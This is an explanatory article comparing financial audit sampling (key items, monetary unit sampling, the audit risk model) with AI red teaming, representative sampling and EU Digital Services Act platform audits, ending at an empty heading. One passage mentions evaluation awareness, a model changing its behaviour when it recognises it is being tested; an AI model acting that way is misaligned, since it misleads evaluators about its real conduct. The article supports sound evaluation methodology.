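# Testing High-Risk Cases in Full and Sampling the Rest in AI Audits

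## How auditors choose what to test, and what AI audits would borrow

An audit is an independent check of whether something, most often a company's accounts, meets stated criteria. Auditors seldom have time to check every entry, so they usually examine some entries one by one, draw a sample from the rest, and use both results to reach a conclusion about the whole account. The *population* is the full set of items the conclusion covers. *Key items* are those the auditor chooses to examine individually because they are large, unusual, risk-prone or have a history of error. The *residual* is the remaining items, from which the sample is drawn.

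People who test AI systems attack a system where they expect it to fail, and they also run it on ordinary requests and count the failures. The attacks partly resemble an auditor's examination of key items, and the ordinary requests partly resemble a sample of the residual, but the accounting rules show where the practices differ.

### Three ways to select items

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for auditors of listed companies. Under its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, an auditor can test all the items in an account, select specific items, use audit sampling, or combine these methods.

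Testing every item makes sense when an account consists of a few large items, when a risk is serious and no other method would give enough evidence, or when software can run the test on the whole population. An auditor may also divide the population into non-overlapping groups, called *strata*, and test every item in only one of them.

Selecting specific items means testing every item that has a chosen characteristic. The characteristic may be a warning sign, such as the item looking suspicious or unusual, or similar items having been wrong before. It may also be monetary value, since an auditor who examines every invoice above a certain amount can cover most of an account's value with few tests.

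Audit sampling means testing only some items in order to learn about all of them. The Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) publishes Australia's text of the international sampling standard. The 2009 version, *ASA 530 Audit Sampling*, applied to periods beginning before mid-December 2021. Its definition of audit sampling requires every item to have a chance of selection. For statistical sampling, the auditor must also know that chance, called the *selection probability*.

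The condition matters because paragraph .27 of AS 1105 doesn't allow auditors to use results from specific items for *projection*, which means extending the error found in a sample to the population it came from. Suppose an auditor picks 40 suspicious-looking invoices out of 1,000 and finds 10 of them wrong. The 25% error rate describes only those 40. Applying it to all 1,000 would predict 250 bad invoices, which is unjustified because the auditor chose the 40 for looking bad. Finding no errors in the 40 wouldn't show that the other 960 were correct either, since the clerks may take more care over invoices that attract attention. *Audit Sampling* (Ang, 2013), written for accountants in Singapore, states more bluntly that tests of specific items provide no audit evidence about the remainder.

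The remainder therefore needs its own test. Under *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on sampling, the items an auditor examines one by one, called key items here, are not part of the pool that is sampled. The auditor projects the sample's error to that pool alone, then adds the errors found in the key items. The receivables case works through this calculation with amounts of money. Auditors choose key items where they have a reason to expect trouble, and sampling is most useful where they have no special knowledge either way.

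These rules may soon depend more on the auditor's assessment of risk. On 5 August 2026 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026) opened a consultation on three of its standards, including the one on audit evidence. Auditors must currently test every material account directly for misstatements, whatever its assessed risk. One proposal would end that requirement, according to the AUASB's summary, *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026).

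### Sampling risk and non-sampling risk

*Sampling risk* is the possibility that an auditor who tests a sample reaches a different conclusion than they would have by applying the same test to every item. For example, 60 payments drawn at random may by chance include none of the unapproved ones. A larger sample reduces this risk.

*Non-sampling risk* covers every other way of getting the answer wrong, and it remains even if the auditor tests everything. The PCAOB's example is an auditor who asks customers to confirm the debts recorded in a ledger, which cannot reveal debts that nobody recorded. An auditor may also look straight at a faulty document and miss the fault. (An amended version of the paragraph on this risk takes effect on 15 December 2026.)

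Both risks also arise in AI audits. If one conversation in 200 goes wrong, a random sample of 300 will miss every failure about 22% of the time, which is sampling risk. If the person or program grading the answers cannot recognise a harmful one, that is non-sampling risk, and testing more conversations will not help. Under AS 1105, evidence from watching staff at work is limited because being watched may change how they work. AI testers have a similar concern about *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves.

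### Targeted testing and representative sampling

The AI counterpart of examining key items is *targeted testing*, a search for failures where the auditor thinks the risk is high. Much of it is red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The working definition of red teaming in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) is structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation.

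The counterpart of sampling the residual is *representative sampling*, in which the auditor draws test cases at random from real or realistic use. The failure rate in this sample estimates the failure's *prevalence*, the share of uses in which it occurs.

The rule against projection also applies to AI audits. If a red team breaks a system in 30 of 100 attempts, nobody can infer from that what share of users will meet the failure. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) explains that the rate depends on the attackers' knowledge, skill, strategy and number of tries. The result is therefore evidence about the search the testers ran. The same paper argues that one verified case in which a model gives usable help with a chemical weapon may still justify restricting access, even if nobody knows how common such cases are. Accountants treat fraud similarly, since finding one fraud ordinarily calls for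 wider inquiry than finding one mistake.

Testing "in full" is harder to apply to AI audits. A financial auditor who decides to examine every invoice above $10,000 can list those invoices and check them all. An AI auditor cannot list every way to ask for a chemical weapon, because attackers can vary the wording, the context, the tools and the course of a long conversation. No finite set of tests covers all these variations, so a clean red-team result is weaker evidence than a clean set of key items. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, and lists factors that affect what a red team finds, including its membership, instructions and access to tools.

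As one remedy, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, proposes running the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability and recording how often the procedure brings it out. Without that rate, a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the testers may have searched poorly. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models, but almost none report the rate.

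### What the population could be

In an AI audit, someone has to choose the population, whereas a ledger already lists it. This choice determines what the audit's conclusion is about.

A log of past conversations is the most convenient population to sample from. It is finite, and an auditor can number the entries and draw from them with a known selection probability. The conclusion then applies to what the system did for those users in that period. It cannot cover uses that nobody had yet tried, just as a sample of recorded debts cannot reveal unrecorded ones. If the system is new, the log contains an earlier system's answers, so the auditor has to run the new system on the old requests.

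Someone deciding whether to release a system cares more about future inputs. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) defines its population as a fixed probability distribution over the inputs the system will receive once deployed. It contrasts this with ordinary software testing, which typically aims to cover possible inputs and outputs evenly. Testers can't sample future inputs, so they sample from a stand-in and need an argument that it resembles those inputs.

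Without such an argument, Kaur shows, a clean test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment, because the failures could all come from inputs that almost never appear in the test but that users send constantly. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This result is little evidence of how closely the benchmark prompts resemble real attacks, for which Kaur knew of no large public collection.

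Every possible input is a poor population for estimating a failure rate, even though it sounds like the most cautious choice. Possible inputs have no natural frequencies, and if every string of characters counts equally, nearly all of them are gibberish. People who choose this population usually want to claim that the system never fails. No sample can establish that, although a single counterexample would refute it.

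A benchmark's own questions are another possible population. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of its publication AI 800-3, distinguishes two meanings of a benchmark score. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The margin of error is larger for generalized accuracy because the benchmark's questions are then a sample from that universe. The questions in that universe may still differ from those users ask.

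### One input, several outputs

An invoice shows the same amount each time an auditor reads it, but a language model may answer the same request differently, partly because it usually picks its words with some randomness. Turning the randomness off does not remove all the variation. Servers process requests in batches, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the numerical result for one request can change depending on its batch.

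An AI model's results can vary widely between runs of the same task. In October 2026, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues gave AI models 100 hard programming tasks, five times each (*ExpertCrowd-SWE*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra earned full credit at least once on 36 tasks, but on all five runs for only 15. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, but on all five runs for only 9. Refusals also vary between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that using a single run per prompt misclassified 7.6% of prompts.

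The natural item in an AI audit is a single use, meaning one input and one output, and prevalence is an average over both. Auditors who count prompts instead lose information. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports four flagged prompts out of 328. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card does not give the number of bad responses among the 1,640, so nobody can work out how often a user would have received one.

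For a representative sample, it is usually better to spend a budget on running many different inputs once each than on rerunning fewer inputs. In the programming tests of Vrdoljak and colleagues, the choice of tasks contributed two to ten times as much uncertainty as rerunning the same tasks did. One run is not enough, however, to examine a key item in full.

### What a clean sample can show

Suppose an auditor draws *n* uses at random and finds no failure. If the prevalence is *p*, one use passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent uses all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The *zero-failure bound* is the prevalence at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

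(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A clean result would be even less likely at any higher prevalence, so the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the prevalence is below about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

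| Random tests, no failures | Upper bound on prevalence (95% confidence) | Failures per million uses still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.87% | about 48,700 |
| 300 | 0.99% | about 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | about 10 |

The row for 60 matches an example in AS 2315, where the auditor's *tolerance*, the largest error rate compatible with a favourable conclusion, is 5%. The auditor can accept if a sample of 60 items has no deviations, but might not if it has two or more. Population size barely matters unless the population is very small, so 300 random conversations provide roughly as much information about a population of ten million as about one of ten thousand.

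Reducing the upper bound on a system's failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many tests. A system used a million times a day could pass 3,000 random tests and still fail almost a thousand times daily. For rare and catastrophic failures, an audit that relies on representative sampling would exhaust its budget long before it could show that the failure rate is acceptably low.

The bound also requires the draws to be independent and to come from the population the conclusion describes, and AI tests often break these conditions. Test writers tend to produce families of paraphrases, which a model tends to pass or fail together. By Kaur's rough correction, 3,000 prompts in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, carry about as much information as 880 independent prompts. If an expert sends a hundred probes and bases each one on the last answer, they count as one trial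 because they are not independent.

Many tests are also small and improvised. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes practitioners who use as few as 10 to 50 cases and decide along the way what to try and when to stop. Even 50 properly randomized cases without a failure would still be consistent with a failure prevalence of 5.8%. A tester who restarts the count after every failure will eventually get a clean run by luck. Li and colleagues have built a bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it before stopping, but it limits the chance that the next use reveals a new kind of failure, not the prevalence of failures.

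The same formula applies to repeated runs of a single key item. After five clean runs of one dangerous request, the chance of failure on that request could still be as high as 45%. Lowering that upper limit to below 1% takes about 300 clean runs.

In each of the six cases below, someone tests the risky part of a population intensively, samples more widely, or does both. The questions are whether the two kinds of result can support one audit conclusion about the whole population, and what the auditor has to know about how each item was chosen for testing.

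## Key items and a sample in the audit of a receivables ledger

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors in the United Kingdom. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* (2023) compared how seven large audit firms, including PwC, Deloitte, KPMG and EY, decide how many items to test. The reviewers entered the same imaginary set of balances into each firm's sample-size calculator. The balances totalled £31.5 million, the risk of error was set to the highest level, and the auditor had no other evidence to rely on. The calculators gave sample sizes of 71 to 79 items.

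The reviewers also entered a *performance materiality* of £1.2 million, which serves here as the auditor's tolerance. Performance materiality is a working limit on errors. Auditors set it below the amount that would mislead readers of the accounts, to leave room for errors they don't find.

The FRC did not say what the balances were. If they are receivables, or unpaid customer invoices, the auditor's main worry is overstatement, such as an invoice for goods that were never shipped or for more than the customer owes.

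### Sampling pounds instead of invoices

If the auditor drew 79 invoices at random, an invoice for £500 would be as likely to be chosen as one for £500,000, although the larger one can contain a thousand times as much error. *Monetary unit sampling* avoids this by treating each pound in the ledger as an item. The auditor draws pounds and examines the invoices they belong to, so an invoice's chance of selection is proportional to its value.

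The auditor lists the invoices with a running total and selects pounds at a fixed interval from a random starting point. With an interval of £400,000 and a random start of 137,250, the auditor selects pound number 137,250, then 537,250, and so on. If the first four invoices are for £90,000, £260,000, £35,000 and £520,000, the running totals are £90,000, £350,000, £385,000 and £905,000. The first selected pound falls in the second invoice and the next in the fourth.

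The sample size comes from the zero-failure bound of about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, where *n* is now the number of pounds selected. To rule out errors above £1.2 million, the auditor needs

(3.0/*n*) × £31.5m = £1.2m, which gives *n* = (31.5/1.2) × 3.0 = 78.75.

This rounds up to 79, the top of the FRC's range. By the same formula, a sample of 71 would give about 93% confidence. According to the FRC, firms generally require 90–95% confidence when the risk is this high, so a single method with slightly different settings could produce the whole range. The interval is £1.2 million divided by 3.0, or £400,000, so each selected pound represents £400,000 of the ledger.

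### Taking out the large invoices

Suppose that a ledger has 16 invoices above £400,000, which total £11.5 million, and that the other invoices total £20 million. The auditor treats the 16 large invoices as key items and examines every one. The auditor then samples the residual at one selection per £400,000, which gives 50 selections.

Separating the large invoices adds no work, because the auditor examines about 66 invoices either way. An invoice bigger than the interval always contains at least one selected pound, so all 16 would have been in the original sample. About 29 of the 79 selected pounds would have fallen in them, with two or more in some invoices.

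Monetary unit sampling therefore selects the large items automatically. The auditor's judgement matters more for small but suspicious invoices. A £30,000 invoice issued to an unknown customer on the last day of the year has only a 7.5% chance of selection, but the auditor can name it a key item to make sure it is examined.

The 16 large invoices make up 37% of the ledger's value, but even a high percentage would not by itself excuse the auditor from testing the rest. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the guide on which most of the seven firms base their methods. One chapter of the guide, *Characteristics of Audit Sampling* (2017), describes a company that has recorded $2 million of new fixed assets. Five large purchases account for $1.6 million and 400 small ones for the remaining $400,000. An auditor who has examined the five has covered 80% of the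 value. Whether to sample the other 400 depends on the tolerance and the risk of error in that $400,000, not on the 80% already examined. The auditor may leave them unsampled if they could not contain a material error, or if other checks have already dealt with the risk. In the receivables ledger, the residual is almost 17 times the tolerance, so the auditor needs some evidence about it.

### Adding the two results

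Suppose the auditor finds one key invoice overstated by £150,000 and nothing wrong with any of the 50 sampled invoices.

The £150,000 counts once. The auditor has examined all 16 key items, so none remain to project it to, and the rule against projection forbids extending it to the residual.

The clean sample gives a best estimate of zero error in the residual, but it cannot exclude some error. The upper limit on that error is 6% (3/50) of £20 million, or £1.2 million. Adding the known £150,000 gives £1.35 million, which is over the tolerance. If the client corrects the invoice, the total falls back to £1.2 million, which is just low enough for the auditor to accept.

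A slightly larger sample would have avoided the problem. Under AS 2315, the PCAOB standard on sampling, the tolerance for the sampled part of an account should ordinarily be lower than the tolerance for the whole account, because the other part may also contain errors. If the auditor had reserved £150,000 for the key items, the tolerance for the residual would have been £1.05 million and the sample size would have been 58 instead of 50. A clean sample of 58 limits the error in the residual to £1.03 million. Adding the uncorrected £150,000 would bring the total to £1.18 million, which is within tolerance.

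### When the sample contains an error

Suppose one of the 50 sampled invoices is overstated by 20%, such as a £10,000 invoice on which the customer owes £8,000. The selected pound represents £400,000 of the ledger, so the auditor projects an error of 20% of £400,000, or £80,000.

*Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the sampling experts at the national offices of six US accounting firms, including the four largest. One expert reported that teams sometimes don't project an error because it looks small, and so miss that the projection plus sampling risk could be material. A team could easily dismiss the £2,000 error above for the same reason.

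The upper limit rises by more than £80,000, because an auditor who has found one error has less reason to think the others are few. The multiplier of 3.0 is the average number of errors per sample at which a sample would have only a 5% chance of containing none. For a sample containing at most one error, the corresponding number is 4.74. The auditor scales the increase of 1.74 by the size of the error, 20%:

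£400,000 × (3.0 + 1.74 × 0.20) ≈ £1.34 million.

| What the auditor finds | Known error in key items | Upper limit for the residual | Total | Within the £1.2m tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | £0 | £1.20m | £1.20m | Just |
| Key invoice wrong by £150,000, not corrected | £0.15m | £1.20m | £1.35m | No |
| Same key invoice, corrected | £0 | £1.20m | £1.20m | Just |
| One sampled invoice overstated by 20% | £0 | £1.34m | £1.34m | No |
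| Both errors, neither corrected | £0.15m | £1.34m | £1.49m | No |

In the fourth row, correcting the sampled invoice removes only £2,000 of the projected error. The other £78,000 is an estimate of errors in invoices that nobody has examined.

An auditor who does not calculate an upper limit might judge the last row very differently. AS 2315 allows the auditor to compare the projected error with the tolerance and judge the sampling risk. In its example, an auditor may be reasonably assured by a projected error of $10,000 against a tolerance of $50,000. The two errors in the ledger project to £230,000 against £1.2 million, which is a similar proportion. But the PCAOB's example assumes a suitable sample size, which should allow for the errors the auditor expects. A sample of 50 is large enough only if it contains no errors. With 64 selections, the same two errors would have given a total just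 under £1.2 million.

Firms differ in how much error they plan for. Of the six that Christensen and colleagues surveyed, two often plan for none, while another plans for errors equal to 20% of the tolerance.

The auditor also has to find out why the invoice was wrong. FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British version of the international sampling standard, notes that errors may share a feature, such as a location or a period. If one branch was using an old price list, the auditor may decide to add all of that branch's invoices to the key items and test them too.

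The British standard lets an auditor treat an error as a one-off and leave it out of the projection only in "extremely rare" circumstances, and only after further work has made the auditor highly certain that the error does not represent others. The American firms' policies varied widely. One firm prohibited the practice, while the expert at another said that it happened less than half the time and that teams could do it without consulting anyone else.

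### How auditors choose key items in practice

All seven firms in the FRC's review let their auditors test key items and then sample the rest. All the calculators the reviewers saw can allow for key items tested separately. Most firms tell staff to look for high values and signs of fraud. Two give limited guidance, almost entirely about size, and two give much more detail on other risks.

The FRC reviewed audits and found that teams rarely recorded why they had chosen their key items. Those that did usually wrote that they had taken everything over 50% of performance materiality, with little or no explanation of why 50% was right. The evidence is thin, since the reviewers looked at selected papers from eight inspections and findings from earlier ones. They also found one good example, in which the team chose specific items by risk, understood the population and documented its reasons.

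In the receivables ledger, 50% of performance materiality is £600,000. Thresholds of £1.2 million and £400,000 have clearer justifications. A misstatement in a single invoice above £1.2 million could exceed the tolerance by itself, and AS 2315 lists such items among its examples of what to examine individually. All six American firms require or encourage auditors to test every item above the tolerance. The £400,000 threshold is justified because monetary unit sampling would select any larger invoice anyway.

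The £600,000 threshold follows from neither argument. It does no harm if the auditor then uses monetary unit sampling with a £400,000 interval, because any invoice between £400,000 and £600,000 is certain to be selected. But if the auditor gives every remaining invoice an equal chance of selection, a £590,000 invoice could easily go unexamined.

Written reasons matter even more when auditors choose key items by risk, because they may then argue that the residual is safer and needs a smaller sample. According to the FRC, firms generally require about 70% confidence for a balance of medium risk, which lowers the multiplier from 3.0 to 1.2 and the sample for the £20 million residual from 50 to 21. An auditor who has removed the suspicious invoices may be justified in using the smaller sample, but must explain in the file why the remaining invoices deserve a lower risk rating.

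The American firms reported confidence levels from 30% to 96% for this kind of test. For the original £31.5 million, with no expected errors, those two levels would give samples of 10 and 85. Auditors use the low levels when they have other evidence. The expert at the firm that goes down to 30% said that level is appropriate when the risks are low and other checks are effective.

Monetary unit sampling was the dominant statistical method among the American firms, but five of the seven firms in the British review expressed no preference between methods. Another preferred it because it is easier to apply consistently. The method remains in official use. The June 2026 edition of GAO's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026), the US government's audit manual, revised its example documentation for monetary unit sampling and says auditors should generally consult a specialist if they apply complex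 statistical concepts.

### Combining the sample with other evidence

So far, the auditor has relied on examining invoices alone. Most audits also draw on the company's *controls*, meaning its procedures for preventing or catching errors, such as a rule that nobody can issue an invoice without a delivery note. If the auditor tests the controls and they work, the sample can be smaller, but it is difficult to decide how much smaller.

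The FRC's review illustrates the calculation with a high-risk balance that requires 90% confidence, of which controls provide 60% and the sample provides 30%. The web version, which software converted from the official PDF, writes this as 60% + 30% = 90%. The addition is not a conversion error, because the PDF has a diagram with the same figures and plus signs between the sources of evidence.

Auditors cannot add confidence levels in this way, because two checks that each gave 60% confidence would together give 120%. The FRC reports that firms credit analytical comparisons and data analytics with up to 60% each, so an auditor could reach this impossible total within the firms' own ranges.

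The usual approach is to multiply the chances of missing an error. An appendix to AS 2315 sets out the *audit risk model*:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD.

AR, audit risk, is the chance that an error larger than the tolerance goes undetected. IR, inherent risk, is how prone the account is to such an error before anyone checks it. CR, control risk, is the chance that the company's controls miss the error. AP is the chance that the auditor's analytical comparisons and other relevant tests miss it, and TD is the chance that the detailed test, here the sample, misses it.

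In the FRC's illustration, the controls miss 40% of such errors and the sample misses 70% of those that remain. With inherent risk at its maximum and no other tests, the audit risk is 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28, so the combined confidence is 72%, below the required 90%.

For the total to reach 90%, the sample can miss at most 25% (0.10/0.40) of the errors that get past the controls, so it needs 75% confidence. It would then catch three-quarters of the remaining 40%, or 30% of the original errors. The diagram correctly gives 30% as the sample's contribution to the total, but the FRC labels it a confidence level. An auditor who entered 30% as the confidence level for the £20 million residual would test 6 invoices instead of the 24 required for 75%. The diagram is a simplified example, and the firms' calculators may well combine the figures correctly.

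Multiplication assumes that the checks fail independently, but a skilful forgery may get past both the company's controls and the auditor who examines the invoice. The true confidence is then lower than the calculated one. The PCAOB warns that the model omits some factors, and it does not require auditors to use the model.

The percentage for controls is also much less well supported than the percentage for a random sample. The FRC notes that confidence levels come from statistics about populations and are hard to assign to other kinds of evidence. At most firms, a central team has therefore set the permitted ranges in advance. Inspectors still found several audits in which the audit team had overestimated the strength of its other evidence and tested too few items to reach a conclusion. The files usually contained no explanation for the estimate. In two cases the audit team had made the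 opposite mistake and tested more items than it needed.

The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's spending, lists a case in which testing transactions contributes even less. In its *Assurance model*, this testing provides 45% confidence towards an overall target of 95%. If the risks multiply, the remaining evidence has to provide about 91% confidence. Auditors who cannot reach the target must find more evidence or limit the scope of their conclusion.

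### Screening every invoice with software

Software can now run some tests on a whole ledger, such as comparing the quantity on every invoice with the quantity on the matching shipping record and listing every mismatch. This might seem to make key items and samples unnecessary.

In June 2024 the PCAOB amended its standards to address this kind of work, which it calls technology-assisted analysis. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, published the board's reasons in *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024). According to the PCAOB's website, the amendments apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so 2026 is the first full calendar year they cover.

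The PCAOB noted that a screen may flag dozens or even hundreds of items. Under its amended standard on responding to risk, *AS 2301*, the auditor's investigation should include determining whether flagged items are errors or point to weaknesses in the company's controls. The auditor can sometimes deal with them as a group, for example when payments differ from invoices only because of exchange rate movements that the contracts allow for and the accounts reflect. Unrelated mismatches may need separate treatment.

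Some accountants who commented on the proposal asked whether they could test a sample of the flagged items. The board did not prescribe an answer. An auditor who sampled the flagged items would be treating them as a stratum, and under the British standard the results would apply only to that stratum.

Under the amended standard, an auditor who selects specific items for testing must also decide whether there is a reasonable possibility that the remaining items contain a material error. If there is, the auditor must test for it.

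Commenters also asked whether a screen of the whole population that flags nothing is enough evidence on its own. The board declined to say, because circumstances vary too much. It said an auditor who has matched every invoice to a shipping record may still need to examine a sample of documents from outside the company, such as customers' orders and cash receipts. The invoices and shipping records both come from the company, so someone who invents a sale can also invent a shipment. Sampling lets the auditor test a few invoices more rigorously than the single check applied to all of them.

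Even outside documents may reach the auditor through the company's computers, where someone could have altered them. The amendments require auditors to evaluate whether this information is reliable. According to a summary by the Center for Audit Quality (2025), the PCAOB relaxed this requirement in a September 2025 policy statement. It will not penalise an auditor for skipping separate tests of the company's procedures or controls if there is at most a remote possibility that someone has changed the information in a way that makes it unreliable.

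Screening has reduced the use of sampling at some firms, most often in tests of revenue. One of the FRC's seven firms expected sampling to become a "last resort". The firms moving away from sampling still expected to use it often, because many clients' data are too poor for the software.

### Four premises behind the arithmetic

The calculation for the ledger rests on four premises, any of which an AI system might fail to meet.

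The first requirement is a complete list of invoices. The £1.2 million limit does not cover unrecorded invoices, and a recorded invoice that is far too low is almost as hard to find. An invoice entered at £4,000 when the customer owes £400,000 has a 1% chance of selection. AS 2315 directs the auditor to look for missing sales in a different source, such as shipping documents. The British standard requires evidence that the population is complete before the auditor draws conclusions from a sample of it.

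The items must also stay fixed. The auditor can count the £150,000 error once and need not recheck the other 15 key invoices, because the amount a customer owed on the balance sheet date does not change between checks. Even in accounting, this condition can fail. If an auditor tests the ledger in October for a year that ends in December, the balance will change after the test. AS 2301 therefore requires further work to cover the remaining months, which should include comparing the two balances and investigating unusual amounts.

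The examination of an invoice must establish whether it is correct. Auditors commonly write to the customer to confirm the debt, and the British standard has rules for unclear results. If the customer sent a payment before the confirmation date and the company received it shortly afterwards, the resulting discrepancy is not an error. If the customer does not reply, the auditor can look for a later payment and check which invoice it was for. If no suitable check is possible, the auditor must treat the invoice as wrong. An unreliable examination would affect both parts of the calculation. If auditors recognised only four out of five errors, the upper limit for the residual after a clean sample would rise from £1.2 million to £1.5 million, and the key items could contain further errors that the auditor had missed.

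Finally, the auditor must draw the sample from the residual at random, with a known selection probability for each item. Many firms also allow *haphazard* selection, in which a person picks items without a system and tries to avoid bias. The FRC found several audits in which the calculator's record listed the selection as "random" although the team had chosen haphazardly. If the team tends to skip invoices with missing paperwork, and these make up a tenth of the residual, a clean sample provides no evidence about £2 million of the ledger, which is more than the tolerance.

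## The European Union's audits of large online platforms

The European Union requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an outside audit every year. The auditors must reach conclusions about recommender systems, advertising systems and automated moderation. The law gives them much the same concepts that financial auditors use. Two full rounds of audit reports and part of a third are now public.

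### Which services need an audit

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a 2022 EU law that covers illegal content, advertising, the protection of minors and other subjects. Its strictest rules apply to services that average more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Digital Services Act*. The companies that run them include Meta, X, Google, TikTok, Temu and Booking.com (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

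The European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides which services are on the list. On 31 August 2026 it added ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot to come under the DSA (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). The first audited period starts four months after the Commission notifies a company, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of the period's start. The first audit of ChatGPT is therefore due around the beginning of 2028.

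### From risk analysis to targeted tests

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for auditors. It divides audit risk into much the same components as the audit risk model for a ledger, but doesn't assign them percentages or multiply them.

The platform must first describe to the auditor its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor uses this information to derive criteria for each obligation and sets a *materiality threshold*, the counterpart of the tolerance in a ledger audit. The threshold may be a number or a description.

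Article 9 requires the auditor to complete a risk analysis for every obligation before carrying out any procedures. The auditor considers the type of service, the social and economic conditions in which it operates, its earlier audits and, where relevant, audits of similar services. If new evidence materially changes the assessment, the auditor must update the analysis.

Article 10(5) requires the auditor, for every obligation, at least to test the platform's internal controls and use analytical procedures to assess whether the platform complied. Article 10(5)(c) also requires direct tests of compliance for obligations about which the auditor has reasonable doubts. Grounds for doubt include the auditor's own scepticism, outside warnings, and events during the audit such as a crisis. The auditor must also run direct tests wherever they seem necessary for a reliable conclusion. These tests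 can be measurements, experiments or other checks, including checks of algorithms.

For example, the DSA bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. An auditor might first inspect the platform's controls and compare its records of advertisements shown to teenagers with its stated policy. If outside reports suggested that teenagers were still seeing targeted advertisements, the auditor would have to test the advertising system too.

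This is a form of targeted testing, but the auditor is choosing obligations, whereas the key items in a ledger are invoices from the same population as the remaining invoices. Each obligation needs its own conclusion, so a DSA auditor can't sample the remaining obligations and project the result. The auditor has to combine targeted and random evidence within an obligation, when selecting the notices, advertisements or recommendations to examine.

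### One sample with two purposes

Article 12 of the European Commission's regulation requires auditors to choose samples "with a view to minimising the detection risk" and to ensure that the samples are representative. The platform may not interfere in the choice.

Detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses a relevant misstatement, meaning an error or omission in what the platform has said or shown. If a platform reports that it keeps harmful videos away from minors, the auditor is most likely to find contrary evidence by looking at recommendations to minors. But a sample concentrated on minors does not resemble the platform's overall traffic.

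Suppose 2% of a platform's recommendations go to minors. Of these, 3% are harmful, compared with 0.2% of recommendations to adults. Harmful recommendations then make up 0.256% of the platform's total. The auditor can examine 1,000 recommendations, drawn either in proportion to traffic or with half from each group.

| Sample of 1,000 | Recommendations to minors | Expected harmful, minors | Expected harmful, adults | Failure rate in the sample |
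|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to traffic | 20 | 0.6 | 1.96 | 0.256% |
| Half from each group | 500 | 15 | 1 | 1.6% |

The proportional sample gives the right overall rate on average, but there is a 54% chance that it contains no harmful recommendation to a minor. The half-and-half sample should contain about 15 such recommendations, enough to show that minors face a problem and to estimate its size. But its raw failure rate is more than six times the platform's.

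The auditor can correct this by weighting each group by its share of traffic: 0.02 × 3% + 0.98 × 0.2% = 0.256%. The overall estimate is still less precise, because the estimate for adults now comes from 500 recommendations instead of 980. The standard error of the overall rate rises from about 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points, while that of the rate for minors falls from 3.8 points to 0.8. An auditor concerned mainly with minors would readily accept a less precise overall rate in return for a more precise rate for minors.

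Article 12 allows auditors to test high-risk cases in full and sample the rest. Where appropriate, they must consider "partitions" of the data and concerns about groups such as minors, vulnerable people and minorities. They must also consider changes during the audited period and how an algorithm personalises its results. Auditors must justify the sample size and method in their report, but Article 12 does not expressly require them to publish selection probabilities or weights. Without these, a reader cannot estimate prevalence from a sample that over-represents some cases.

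The auditor also has to know who is a minor. If the platform relies on the age users enter, a 12-year-old who claimed to be 19 is counted in the adult stratum. Sampling more recommendations from accounts labelled as minors would miss that child, and weighting the results would not correct the wrong label.

*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) notes that a sample of posts drawn before moderation shows what people try to upload, while one drawn afterwards shows what users are likely to see. The later sample omits everything the platform has removed, so an auditor cannot use it to check whether those removals were justified. The paper also cites research on X in which the available data shrank by about 2% a month over the first 18 months after publication. An auditor who waits until the end of the year may therefore no longer have the full population to sample from.

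They recommend separate samples for different risks, taken at times that suit the risk, such as the weeks before an election. Two people would classify each post independently, and a panel of experts would settle disagreements. But dividing the population further soon becomes impractical, because the 27 member states and three types of content already make 81 strata before the auditor separates users by age or language.

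### Sample sizes in the published reports

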